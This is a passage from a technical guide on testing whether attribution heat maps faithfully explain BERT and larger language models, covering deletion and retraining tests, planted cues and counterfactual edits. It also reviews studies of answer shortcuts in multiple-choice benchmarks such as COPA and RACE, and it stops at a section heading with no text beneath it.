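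Deletion also produces unnatural inputs, and a good sufficiency score can reflect a model's odd behaviour on them. Feng and colleagues reduced the question about Tesla to the word "did", and the model was more confident with that word alone than with the full question. The word therefore has a sufficiency of −0.13, which is better than the full question's score of 0.

#### Results on CommonsenseQA

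ERASER includes a version of CommonsenseQA in which people highlighted the words that support the right answer. DeYoung and colleagues tested scoring methods on a BERT model with a recurrent network on top. This combined model answered 48.7% of the questions correctly. In the table, agreement measures how consistently the highlighted words rank above the others, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
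|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.606 | 0.080 | 0.217 |
| Gradient | 0.585 | 0.124 | 0.226 |
| LIME | 0.544 | 0.223 | 0.143 |
| Random scores | 0.594 | 0.072 | 0.224 |

LIME scored best on both deletion measures but matched people's highlights worst, even worse than random scores did. Anyone who chose a method by its agreement with people would have picked attention, which barely beat random scores on the deletion measures. Gradients beat random scores on comprehensiveness but not on sufficiency.

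LIME has an advantage on this test because it also computes its scores by removing words. Without the random row for comparison, an agreement of 0.606 might look respectable, and a comprehensiveness of 0.080 might look like evidence that attention had found words that affect the prediction.

### Removing words and retraining

When a prediction changes after deletion, we can't tell whether the model lost useful information or simply met an input unlike its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed to separate these by retraining. Their test, called ROAR for "remove and retrain", has four steps:

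1. Compute attribution scores for every training and test example.
2. Replace the highest-scoring part of each example with a fixed, uninformative value.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test set. If the scores found the useful information, accuracy should fall a lot.

Hooker and colleagues showed how much retraining matters by replacing random pixels in photographs. An image classifier was right 76.68% of the time on complete photographs, but only 0.5% of the time when 90% of the pixels were replaced. A network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from the unfamiliar inputs, not from missing information.

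They also built a small dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they had removed all 12 useless features.

Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random scores in this test on photographs. Two methods that combine scores from 15 noisy copies of the image did much better. One averages the squared scores, and the other takes the variance of the scores. Averaging the scores without squaring them did worse than using a single set of scores.

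ROAR's main weakness is that it tests a different model from the one we want to explain. Suppose BERT chose the good mood because of the article "a". If we remove "a" from every option and retrain, the new BERT may learn another shortcut and be just as accurate. The ROAR result would then suggest that "a" was unimportant, although the original model depended on it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with redundant features and recommend testing several levels of removal, since accuracy should drop once all the substitutes are gone.

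The pattern of removed words could also reveal the answer. The scores depend on the original model's prediction, so the positions of the masks may differ between the option it chose and the others, and a new model could learn from that difference. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) identifies a persistent bias in this test towards blurry attribution maps. Blurriness is easier to define for images than for text, so it's unclear how much this bias affects word scores.

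ROAR also takes a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 altered datasets to test 18 sets of scores, and trained five networks for each setting. For BERT, Madsen and colleagues' masked fine-tuning is usually more practical, because one retrained model can be used to test every attribution method at every level of masking. We then compute the attribution scores on that model, so we explain and test the same model.

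### Planting a known cue

If we plant a cue ourselves, we know which words a faithful map should highlight. Bastings and colleagues did this for the earlier comparison of gradient length and gradient × input, mixing texts that contained made-up tokens with the original training data. They used three kinds of cue:

- One token: "#0" means label 0, and "#1" means label 1.
- A token in context: "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if a third made-up token is also present.
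- An ordered pair: "#0" before "#1" means label 0, and the reverse order means label 1.

For the ordered pair, they also insert single tokens into ordinary texts without changing the label, so that neither token predicts the label on its own. As before, comparing accuracy with and without this training confirms that the model relies on the cue.

The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for short film reviews. Integrated gradients used [MASK] as the baseline for BERT and an unknown-word token for the LSTM, and LIME used 3,000 samples.

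| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 99% | 99% | 100% | 95% | 50% | 51% |
| Gradient × input | 29% | 58% | 31% | 100% | 76% | 92% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 58% | 71% | 100% | 87% | 71% |
| LIME | 98% | 88% | 77% | 100% | 84% | 85% |

Gradient length was the best method for all three cues on BERT but the worst for all three on the LSTM, where the best method depended on the cue. On the LSTM, integrated gradients did best with the token in context, and gradient × input did best with the ordered pair. A developer who had tested only single tokens on the LSTM would have found almost no difference between the methods.

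Results also depended on the dataset. With a token in context, LIME found 88% of the planted tokens in short film reviews, 77% in long ones and 59% in Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. A method's settings mattered as much. For the single token in short reviews, integrated gradients on BERT found 71% with a [MASK] baseline and 29% with a zero-vector one. In the Wikipedia comments, it found 69% when applied to the model's score and 28% when applied to the probability.

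Bastings and colleagues also measured how far down the ranking a reader must go to find every planted token. For the token in context in long reviews, LIME placed 77% of the planted tokens at the top, but a reader had to go down an average of 97 positions to find both, because LIME often ranked one high and the other far below it. With gradient length, the average was 2.

"Will You Find These Shortcuts?" recommends repeating its planted-token test for each new task and model. For a multiple-choice BERT, we could put "#0" or "#1" in the premise, put one of them in each option, and label the option whose token matches the premise's as correct. BERT would then have to compare the premise with the options to use the tokens, as it must for real questions. A good attribution method should rank the planted tokens above all others.

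A method that passes may still fail on other questions. Planted cues are short and completely reliable, but without them BERT may combine weak evidence from many ordinary words. The protocol best suits someone looking for a particular kind of shortcut, such as those researchers have found in real datasets.

### Predicting the response to an edit

Readers often use an attribution map to guess how the model would respond to a different text. If "hummed" has a high score, they expect replacing it with "sobbed" to affect the prediction. In *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) tested such guesses on RoBERTa models that answer questions about a text. Their edits produce readable sentences, so they avoid the unnatural inputs that deletion tests create.

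One set of questions is about whether two things share a property, such as "Were Ulrich Walter and Léopold Eyharts both from Germany?" The text describes one as German and the other as serving in the French Air Force. Ye and colleagues tried all four combinations of "French" and "German" in those places and recorded whether the model's answer ever changed. They then tried to predict this using only the attribution map of the original text, predicting a change if the total score of the two nationality words exceeded a threshold.

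In one case, the model correctly answered that two films were both documentaries, but it still answered "yes" when either or both films were changed to romances. Integrated gradients and DiffMask gave high scores to both occurrences of "documentary", which would mislead a reader into assuming that the model had compared them.

The test covered two more situations. In one, the question has two parts, and the edit adds a sentence that answers only the first. A model that ignores the second part will be misled by this sentence. In the other, the added sentence resembles the question but doesn't answer it. The table shows how often each method predicted correctly whether the model's answer would change.

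| Basis for the prediction | Shared property | Two-part questions | Misleading sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the more common outcome | 52.0% | 56.0% | 52.1% |
| The model's confidence | 64.0% | 66.0% | 58.3% |
| LIME | 72.0% | 74.0% | 67.7% |
| Kernel SHAP-style Shapley estimates | 72.0% | 76.0% | 65.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 72.0% | 72.0% | 61.6% |
| Scores for pairs of tokens | 84.0% | 78.0% | 70.0% |

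Word scores carried useful information, since predictions based on them were more accurate than always guessing the most common outcome or relying on the model's confidence. But even the best word scores led to wrong predictions on more than a quarter of the shared-property questions. Ye and colleagues' own method did best in all three situations. It applies integrated gradients to the attention weights, one layer at a time, and scores pairs of tokens.

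These accuracies are somewhat too high, because the researchers chose each method's threshold to give the best result on the same questions. The first two columns also cover only 50 questions each, so the lead of 84% over 72% is a difference of six questions. The third column covers 276 questions and shows a much smaller lead.

None of the methods could capture some changes in the model's behaviour. Reordering the paragraphs often changed its answer, probably because training had biased it towards answers in certain positions. A map of word scores cannot show such a bias.

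Before editing the humming question, we could write down how we expect the gap to change. If the map gives "hummed" a large share of the gap and "woman" a small one, replacing "hummed" with "sobbed" should lower the gap, and replacing "woman" with "man" should barely change it. Testing a few dozen such predictions, including some for low-scoring words, would show whether the maps are useful for the questions we care about.

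### A hidden password in a long prompt

Current generative models often receive thousands of tokens at once. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested seven attribution methods by hiding a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long, unrelated text and ending the prompt with a request for the password. They first checked that the model answered correctly, then computed the hit ratio, which is the share of the total score that goes to the hidden sentence, the final question and the general instructions at the start.

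The table shows six of the results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. AtMan measures the effect of reducing the model's attention to a token, AT2 fits a linear model, and ABO is the researchers' proposed fix. The last two columns, calculated from the hit ratios, compare the average score of a relevant token with that of an irrelevant one.

| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio, 4,000 tokens | Relevant vs irrelevant, 1,000 | Relevant vs irrelevant, 4,000 |
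|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.50% | 1.88% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient length | 11.49% | 2.28% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Gradient × input | 12.20% | 1.68% | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| AtMan | 19.94% | 4.34% | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| AT2 | 21.15% | 6.62% | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| ABO | 41.75% | 18.83% | 8.8 | 12.1 |

Every existing method gave most of its total score to irrelevant text, even at 1,000 tokens. Much of that score went to punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of". The best existing method had a hit ratio of under 6% on two other models with inputs of 10,000 tokens.

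Much of this decline at long lengths, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a collapse, comes from the growing number of irrelevant tokens. Only about 75 tokens are relevant, so a 4,000-token input has more than 50 irrelevant tokens for each relevant one, and the irrelevant tokens' small scores add up. AT2's relevant tokens stood out slightly more at 4,000 tokens than at 1,000. The two gradient methods, however, barely distinguished relevant text from irrelevant text at 4,000 tokens, if at all. The hit ratio matters most for adding up scores over whole passages, while the relative scores matter more for finding the highest-scoring words.

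The test also assumes that irrelevant text doesn't influence the model. The model must have used the hidden sentence, because the password appears nowhere else, but the surrounding text could still make it more or less confident. Some of the score assigned to that text might therefore be faithful.

#### The proposed repair

Attention bias optimization (ABO) starts from an experiment in which a prompt contained three contradictory passwords. The model tended to give the first. When the researchers increased its attention to the second, that password's probability rose from about 14% to about 40%, and the answer changed.

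ABO uses this effect to score tokens. It adds a number α_j to the attention score of token j, before the softmax, in every head and layer. It then searches for the values that make the target word y likely while keeping most of the additions small:

```
minimise  −log p(y | input, α) + λ Σ_j σ(α_j)
```

Here σ maps each α_j to a value between 0 and 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The resulting α values are the token scores.

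ABO's hit ratio is much higher partly because this penalty favours giving high scores to only a few tokens. A pruning test is better evidence because it depends on how the tokens are ranked, not on how concentrated the scores are. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the top 5% of tokens in long question-answering prompts, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 51.2% of the time with ABO's ranking and 36.2% with AT2's. When they kept half of the tokens, accuracy was nearly the same, at 81.7% with ABO and 81.2% with AT2.

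ABO is slow because it runs a new optimisation for each explanation, and its results can vary between runs. Its scores also measure something slightly different from those of the other methods. A high α_j means that more attention to token j would make the answer more likely, which may differ from what the token contributed under the model's normal attention.

### When a test keeps more text for some methods

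A deletion test is fair only if it removes the same amount of text for every method. ERASER's test does this by removing a fixed percentage of tokens. Some newer tests instead keep each token at random, with a probability equal to its attribution score. This "soft" deletion uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order, but it keeps more of the text for methods whose scores are higher on average.

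Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, show how much soft sufficiency is distorted when methods keep different shares of the words. Unlike ERASER's sufficiency, soft sufficiency is higher when the kept words preserve the output better. They propose raising every score to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 keep 37% of the words on average. Their square roots, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, keep 53% and leave the ranking unchanged. The corrected result is the area under a curve covering shares from 5% to 95%.

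The following results are for film reviews and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention.

| Method | Average words kept | Original soft sufficiency | Corrected soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
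| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |

In the original test, random scores came second because they kept 80 words, while most real methods kept about 20 or fewer. After the correction, random scores came last and value zeroing rose from last to second. The two columns of results use different scales, so only the rankings can be compared across them.

The corrected test still doesn't show large differences. On the soft version of comprehensiveness, random scores (0.412) beat integrated gradients (0.410) and plain gradients (0.399) on the same reviews. Huang and Chan also found that most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the words. They aren't sure whether the models need that much context or the methods rank the top words badly.

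A single dataset can also skew an average. Grad-ELLM had the best average soft comprehensiveness for Llama across five datasets, at 0.919, but its lead came from one set of yes/no questions, where scores exceeded 2. On the other four, it averaged 0.550, slightly below attention and value zeroing.

### What to report with a set of scores

Sarpong and Commey identify five choices that determine what attribution scores mean. The table gives an example of each for the humming question. No single method involves all five, so a user should report those that apply.

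| Choice | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a word to be absent? | [MASK] replaces it in both sequences |
| Reference | What do the scores compare the input with? | All words masked, [CLS] and [SEP] kept |
| Path | Which inputs lie between the reference and the text? | A straight line with 50 steps |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered texts does the method sample? | 1,000 random sets of words, with closer texts weighted more |
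| Conservation rule | How does the method divide relevance between layers? | Attention weights and normalisation held constant |

For a multiple-choice BERT, readers also need to know which fine-tuned model and random seed produced the prediction, and whether the target was an option score, a probability or the gap between two options. The report should state how each token's 768 components were reduced to one score, and whether scores were combined across the copies of the premise, which is repeated with each option. For integrated gradients, it should also give the completeness gap.

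A report of a deletion test should state how many words were removed, what replaced them, and the result for random scores under the same conditions. For a planted-cue test, it should state the type of cue and the model's accuracy with and without the special training. If a second baseline or seed changes the top words, the report should show both maps.

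## What the maps say about BERT on multiple-choice questions, checked against experiments

Some researchers have used attribution to argue that BERT uses relevant knowledge when it answers multiple-choice questions. Others have altered the questions or the training data and concluded that it mostly matches keywords and exploits shortcuts. The two groups rarely test the same thing, and a heat map for a correct answer is often consistent with both conclusions.

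### Links between an answer and the key concept

The most detailed attribution study scores BERT's attention weights instead of its input tokens. CommonsenseQA suits this kind of study because each question starts from a known key concept in the dataset's concept graph. For example, the graph links "bird" to "cage", "windowsill" and "countryside", and a crowd-worker wrote a question about a bird so that only one of the three was the correct answer.

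Cui and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the attention weights of the smaller BERT, with weights of zero as the baseline. For each of the 12 heads in the last layer, they found which option had the strongest link to the key concept, then counted the heads for which it was the right answer.

| Heads that linked the right answer most strongly | Questions | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | 10.1% |
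| 2 | 148 | 51.4% |
| 4 | 207 | 66.7% |
| 6 | 119 | 81.5% |
| 8 | 43 | 74.7% |
| 9 | 13 | 84.6% |

Accuracy rises steeply up to six heads and then levels off. The last row covers only 13 questions, of which BERT got 11 right.

Part of this trend may be circular, because an option with a high score tends to have large attributions everywhere, including on its link to the key concept. But raw attention weights, which don't depend on the output, gave a similar trend. Accuracy was 20.9% when no head attended most strongly from the right answer to the key concept, and 100% on the 36 questions where all 12 heads did.

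Cui and colleagues also removed attention heads and found that accuracy fell much faster when they started with the heads whose links most often picked out the right answer. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, although removing a head also removes everything else it does.

BERT must use more than the link. Three of the five options in each question are linked to the key concept in the graph, so a model that relied only on whether a link exists would be right about a third of the time. BERT was right 58.6% of the time.

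The links may also reflect word association more than knowledge. Cui and colleagues tested a simple version of this explanation by counting how often words occur together in a million Wikipedia documents. The right answer was the option that occurred most often with the key concept in only 18.2% of questions, slightly below the 20% expected by chance. That rules out raw co-occurrence as an explanation, but BERT could have learned subtler associations in pre-training.

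### Word maps of right answers

*LRG at SemEval-2021 Task 4* contains two word-level maps for questions with a blank and five options. The BERT model reads the article and question once, predicts the missing word, and picks the option with the highest score. For an article about delayed elections in Haiti, the right answer is "legislative", and the high-scoring words in the map include "senate", "senators", "municipal" and "President". For an article about sugar taxes, the right answer is "food", and "calories", "beverages" and "sugary drinks" score highly in the map.

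The competition tested whether models can choose abstract words in the first task and general words in the second. The team takes the maps as evidence that BERT learned both concepts, but the evidence is weak. The highlighted words all relate to the article's topic, so a model that chose the option closest to the topic could produce similar maps. "Snacks", a wrong option in the second question, fits "calories" and "sugary" about as well as "food" does. A contrastive map of "food" against "snacks" would be a better test, because it would show which words favoured the more general option. The team also shows only one correctly answered question per task, with the ten highest-scoring words in each.

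Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*, looked for patterns across whole datasets, using a BERT that answers questions by selecting words from a passage. They applied integrated gradients at every layer and examined the five passage words that scored highest in each. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the share of these words that also appeared in the question fell from 23% in the first layer to 12% in the last, while the share that belonged to the answer rose from 27% to 35%.

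For questions that begin "how many", more of the passage's numbers scored highly in the later layers, including wrong ones, yet BERT answered 87% of these questions exactly right. In one passage the answer was "eight", but "four" and "second" also scored highly. Ramnath and colleagues describe this as BERT focusing on confusing words and can't explain why it still answers correctly. They scored each word by the length of its attribution vector, which doesn't show whether the word counted for or against the answer. "Four" could therefore have scored highly because it counted against the answer, as it might if BERT compared the numbers and rejected the wrong ones.

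### Shortcuts in the options

A model that sees only the options of a COPA question should do no better than guessing. Kavumba and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the options alone, and it was right 59.6% of the time. They traced this to words that appear more often in right options or more often in wrong ones. In 21.2% of the training questions, "a" appears in only one of the two options, and that option is right 57.5% of the time. An option that contains "the" when the other doesn't is right only 38.8% of the time.

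The data can contain a shortcut that BERT doesn't use. To test whether BERT used this one, Kavumba and colleagues split the 500 test questions into 190 easy ones, which the options-only model got right in all three of its runs, and 310 hard ones. They also wrote a mirrored version of every training question, with the same options but a new premise that makes the other option right. In the mirrored humming question, the premise is "The woman trembled" and the answer is "She was nervous". In the combined, balanced training set, every option is right once and wrong once, so no word in the options predicts the answer.

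| Model and training data | Easy questions | Hard questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original COPA | 83.9% | 71.9% | 76.5% |
| BERT, balanced COPA | 74.7% | 74.4% | 74.5% |
| RoBERTa, original COPA | 91.6% | 85.3% | 87.7% |
| RoBERTa, balanced COPA | 88.9% | 89.0% | 89.0% |

Balanced training almost entirely removed the 12-point gap found with the original data. This is good evidence that the gap came from BERT using word cues, rather than from the easy questions being easier for other reasons. The result also shows that BERT can answer about three quarters of COPA without those cues. Some of the change may come from having twice as much training data, since a balanced set of the original size left a gap of 4 points, with BERT scoring 76.8% on easy questions and 72.8% on hard ones. *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons* reports the same pattern for the smaller RoBERTa,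 where balanced training cut the gap from 8.7 points to 0.3.

#### Word scores before and after balancing

Kavumba and colleagues also used attribution to see which words BERT had stopped relying on. They computed each token's gradient length as a share of the total for the question, then averaged the shares over the test set. The table lists the five words whose shares fell most after balanced training.

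| Word | Share, original COPA | Share, balanced COPA | How often an option with this word was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| woman | 7.98% | 4.84% | 25% |
| mother | 5.16% | 3.95% | 75% |
| went | 6.00% | 5.15% | 73% |
| down | 5.52% | 4.93% | 71% |
| into | 4.07% | 3.51% | 40% |

Four of the five words were strong cues in the original data, including "woman", which usually marked a wrong option. The attributions therefore agree with the accuracy results. But "a" isn't in the table, even though the paper marks it in the humming question as a cue that BERT exploits. The evidence that BERT uses word cues in general is much stronger than the evidence that it uses "a". The pattern was also less clear for weaker cues, and RoBERTa showed no trend.

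#### Options that attract BERT to any question

RACE has a stronger shortcut. Lin and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each question with an option from an unrelated question. When the new option was "A, B and C", accuracy fell from 61.4% to 9.4% for the smaller BERT and from 68.1% to 16.7% for the larger one, both below the 25% expected from guessing.

Because BERT scores each option separately, it can judge "A, B and C" only from the passage, the question and how often such options were right in training. If exam-writers mostly include "A, B and C" when it is the right answer, scoring it highly is a reasonable guess on RACE, but it doesn't require understanding the passage. BERT can also score ordinary statements too highly. The option "The passage doesn't tell us the end of the story of the movie" lowered the smaller model's accuracy to 38.1%.

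Irrelevant options of this kind didn't fool people. Twenty volunteers got 94% right on ten questions that included one and 90% on ten unmodified questions. The bias seems to come from fine-tuning, because the options BERT tended to choose before fine-tuning were unrelated to those it tended to choose afterwards.

Lin and colleagues largely fixed the problem by adding a fifth option to every training question, drawn from the 400 irrelevant options that attracted the models most. The smaller BERT then scored 57.6% with "A, B and C" present and 60.1% on the original questions. It also became less attracted to 600 irrelevant options that weren't in the training data.

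#### When success without the question isn't a shortcut

Current models can also answer many questions from the options alone, but sometimes by more legitimate methods. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gave 12 language models only the options from three benchmarks. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on school science questions.

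In their written reasoning, the models sometimes used shallow tricks, such as choosing the "messiest" number, but more often they recalled facts, ruled out false options or tried to work out the missing question. When they guessed the missing question on the science benchmark, the guess matched the real question in 83% of the cases they answered correctly and 9% of those they answered incorrectly. The written reasoning may not be fully faithful, though it passed three standard checks.

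*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed questions, uses this distinction. It flags a shortcut only if models choose the right option without seeing the question and also guess the question incorrectly. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) adds that a model that sees the full question doesn't necessarily use an available shortcut. For BERT on COPA, the effect of balanced training is therefore more informative than the 59.6% score from options alone.

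### How much of the passage does BERT read?

In *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2019) corrupted the training data instead of the options. They fine-tuned the larger BERT on questions with shuffled or missing text, then tested it on the original questions.

| Change to the training data | RACE, middle school | RACE, high school |
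|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 64.7% |
| Question's words shuffled | 72.7% | 62.5% |
| Passage's words shuffled | 63.2% | 56.6% |
| Question removed | 57.7% | 57.8% |
| Passage removed | 48.1% | 51.5% |
| Passage and question removed | 41.9% | 45.3% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Si and colleagues conclude that BERT mainly learns which keywords lead to the right answer and doesn't need correct syntax. The experiment doesn't establish the second claim, because BERT had already learned a great deal about word order in pre-training and could still use that knowledge on the test passages, which were intact. The results show that BERT can learn much of the task from shuffled passages, but it may still rely on word order in normal ones. Still, its 41.9% accuracy after training on options alone is well above guessing, which suggests that RACE's options contain useful cues.

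In their other experiments, they tested keyword matching more directly by training BERT normally and changing only the test questions. In one, they scrambled the question and its wrong options together and added the result to the end of the passage. Accuracy on the middle-school questions fell from 75.6% to 41.0%. In another, they replaced the wrong options with scrambled sentences from the passage. On MCScript, a set of two-option questions about everyday activities, accuracy fell from 87.7% to 14.5%, which means BERT usually chose the scrambled sentence over the right answer.

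Matching words clearly make BERT more likely to choose an option. But scrambled text is as unlike BERT's training data as the masked text in a deletion test, and fine-tuning did not train BERT to reject ungrammatical options, so it may depend less on matching words when all the options are proper sentences.

#### Adding an option's words one at a time

Si and colleagues traced one of these failures on the question "When did they bring total $38.25?", where the right answer was "when pizza delivered". They started with an empty wrong option and added the words of a scrambled one in order, one at a time. The table gives some of the steps.

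| Word just added | Probability of the right answer before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.798 | 0.794 |
| number | 0.794 | 0.458 |
| counter | 0.458 | 0.583 |
| found | 0.496 | 0.265 |
| call | 0.216 | 0.099 |

A Shapley value would average such changes over many orders. Here there is only one order, so the drop of 0.336 for "number" may depend on which words came before it.

The cause of the drop is also uncertain. Si and colleagues think BERT matched "number" to "38.25" in the question, but the passage contains "found a number to call", so BERT may have matched the word there instead. The scores show that the word mattered but not which match BERT used. Replacing "number" in the passage with "phone line" would help to decide between the two.

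#### Simple matching and human reading times

The simplest kind of keyword matching can't explain BERT's success on RACE. In *Human attention during goal-directed reading comprehension relies on task optimization*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built two models that choose the option whose words are most similar to the passage's words. The model that compared spelling answered 25.6% of 800 high-school questions correctly, and the one that compared word meanings answered 27.3%. Fine-tuned BERT and two of its relatives, RoBERTa and ALBERT, averaged 73%. If BERT matches keywords, it must have learned which words matter and how to combine them.

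Zou and colleagues also tracked people's eyes as they read these passages to answer a question they had already seen. They then fitted a linear regression to predict how long people looked at each passage word, using the attention weights from [CLS] to that word in all 144 of BERT's heads.

The correlation between predicted and actual reading times was about 0.5 for pre-trained models, compared with about 0.2 for simple word matching. Fine-tuning on RACE increased the correlation for questions about details but not for questions about the whole passage. In the fine-tuned models, attention in the deeper layers also tended to be higher on words that other people had marked as relevant to the question.

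These results suggest that fine-tuning directs some of BERT's attention to relevant text, but they are weaker evidence about what determines its answers. The regression combined the heads to best fit human reading, and that combination needn't be the one that matters most to the option score. Even networks with random weights reached a correlation of about 0.3. One likely reason is that people look longer at long words, and BERT splits those words into several tokens, whose attention weights Zou and colleagues added up. The review *Through the Looking Glass* warns more generally that similar patterns of attention and gaze don't imply the same mechanism.

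### Causal understanding or word association?

A map of the humming question might highlight "hummed", "good" and "mood". These words would score highly whether BERT had learned that good moods cause humming or only that the words belong together.

Han and Wang (2021), in *Doing Good or Doing Right?*, found that the larger BERT relies heavily on association. Their BERT scored 69.5% on COPA, little more than the 66.8% of a model that only measures how similar two texts are. They then ran three tests:

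- They chose at random whether to ask for a cause or an effect, by changing the order of premise and option. Accuracy, measured against the original answers, was 69.0%. A model that paid attention to the question would have fallen to about 60%, because half of the questions no longer had a right answer.
- They gave BERT a real cause and a real effect of the same premise as its two options. It scored 51.5%, about the same as guessing.
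- They added the premise itself as a third option. Accuracy fell to 11.6%, compared with 59.3% when the third option was a random wrong one.

The third test is artificial, since no COPA question offers its own premise as an answer. The first two use ordinary sentences and are more convincing. COPA's wrong options are usually neither a cause nor an effect, so a model can do well without using the question.

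Balanced training didn't help with any of this. BERT still scored 51.1% on the choice between cause and effect, so the training removed its reliance on word cues but not on association. Han and Wang raised accuracy on this choice to 64.1% with a penalty that pushes the two option scores together when the premise and option are in the wrong order.

#### Edits that separate the explanations

We can test the humming question in the same way. The table shows what BERT should choose if it relies only on the article "a", only on word association, or on an understanding of causes.

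| Edit | Only "a" | Only association | Causal understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the premise to "The woman trembled." | good mood | nervous | nervous |
| Change the options to "She was in good spirits." and "She had a nervous feeling." | nervous feeling | good spirits | good spirits |
| Change "She was nervous." to "Her sister recognised the tune." | good mood | the tune | good mood |
| Make the same change, but ask for the effect | good mood | the tune | the tune |
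| Change "She was nervous." to "She was not in a good mood." | no preference | little preference | good mood |

The third and fourth edits assume that "hummed" is more closely associated with "tune" than with "good mood", which we could check with a text-similarity model. If BERT chooses the tune in both edits, it is probably ignoring whether the question asks for a cause or an effect. The first edit gives the same result whether BERT relies on association or causal understanding, so passing it only rules out a shortcut in the options.

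Testing one question isn't enough, because BERT can answer any single edited version correctly by luck, or it can combine several kinds of evidence. Han and Wang's test of causes against effects applies the third and fourth edits to 500 premises. For a smaller check, a few dozen questions and several fine-tuned models would be a reasonable start.

Han and Wang also give an example where a map and an edit agree. The premise is "The man's voice projected clearly throughout the auditorium", and the right cause is "He spoke into the microphone". Two versions of DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, chose it. Masking one word at a time showed that the ordinary version relied most on "He" and "spoke", while the version trained with the penalty relied most on "microphone". Han and Wang then changed the wrong option to "Everyone heard him", which is an effect rather than a cause. The ordinary version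 now chose the wrong option, but the version trained with the penalty did not. The maps showed a difference between the models that their original answers did not, although this is one example, chosen because the two models disagreed.

### From a map to an edited question

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, turned this into a procedure. They computed maps for many questions, formed a hypothesis about what the model was ignoring or overusing, and wrote new questions to test it. None of their three models was BERT, but the procedure works for any model whose gradients are available.

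Their first model answers questions about images. It correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were. Integrated gradients gave high scores to very few words, and "symmetrical" wasn't one of them. The model still answered "very" when asked how spherical the bricks were. Across many questions, words such as "what", "how" and "there" often had the highest scores, while nouns often had very low ones.

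This suggested two kinds of edit. If the model ignores nouns, changing the subject of a question shouldn't affect the answer. Mudrakarta and colleagues replaced the subjects with unrelated nouns that usually had low scores, and the model kept its answer on 75.6% of the questions it had originally got right. If the model overuses general words, adding a meaningless phrase made of such words should lead it to wrong answers. To test this, the researchers compared phrases made of high-scoring words with similar phrases made of low-scoring ones, and ran the same comparison on a model that answers questions about tables.

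| Phrases added to the question | Accuracy on images | Accuracy on tables |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 33.5% |
| High-scoring words, such as "in not a lot of words" | 19.0% | 3.3% |
| Low-scoring words, such as "tell me" or "please answer" | 46.9% | 27.1% |

The last two rows combine the effects of several phrases. Comparing them matters most, because any added phrase might confuse a model. The phrases based on high-scoring words did far more damage, which is evidence that the models had a weakness and that the attributions revealed it.

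In another test, they deleted every word except "color" from the image questions, and the model kept more than half of its original accuracy. But most of that accuracy came from the image, because the model kept 44.3% of its original accuracy with no question at all.

Their third model finds answers in a passage. Earlier researchers had fooled such models by adding a sentence to the passage that resembles an answer but isn't one. Mudrakarta and colleagues expected this attack to fail more often when the added sentence left out a noun or adjective from the question that had a high attribution score. In 1,000 cases, the attack failed 63% of the time when such a word was missing and 40% of the time otherwise, so the attributions helped predict the model's mistakes, though far from perfectly.

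They also made some failed attacks work by putting the high-scoring word back into the added sentence. One question asked where Victoria ranks in Australia by gross state product, and "Australia" had a high score. An added sentence about Adelaide's rank in New Zealand didn't fool the model, but a version with "Australia" did. However, they also moved that version to the start of the passage, so the word may not be the only reason it worked, and a cleaner test would change only the word.

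The same loop can start from a model's written reasoning instead of a heat map. Balepur and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro four options without the question: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. It chose the engine, which was right, and wrote in its reasoning that the other three belong in a kitchen. When they replaced the engine with a gas stove, which was also a right answer to the hidden question, the model chose the glass bottle.

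## What a heat map cannot tell its reader

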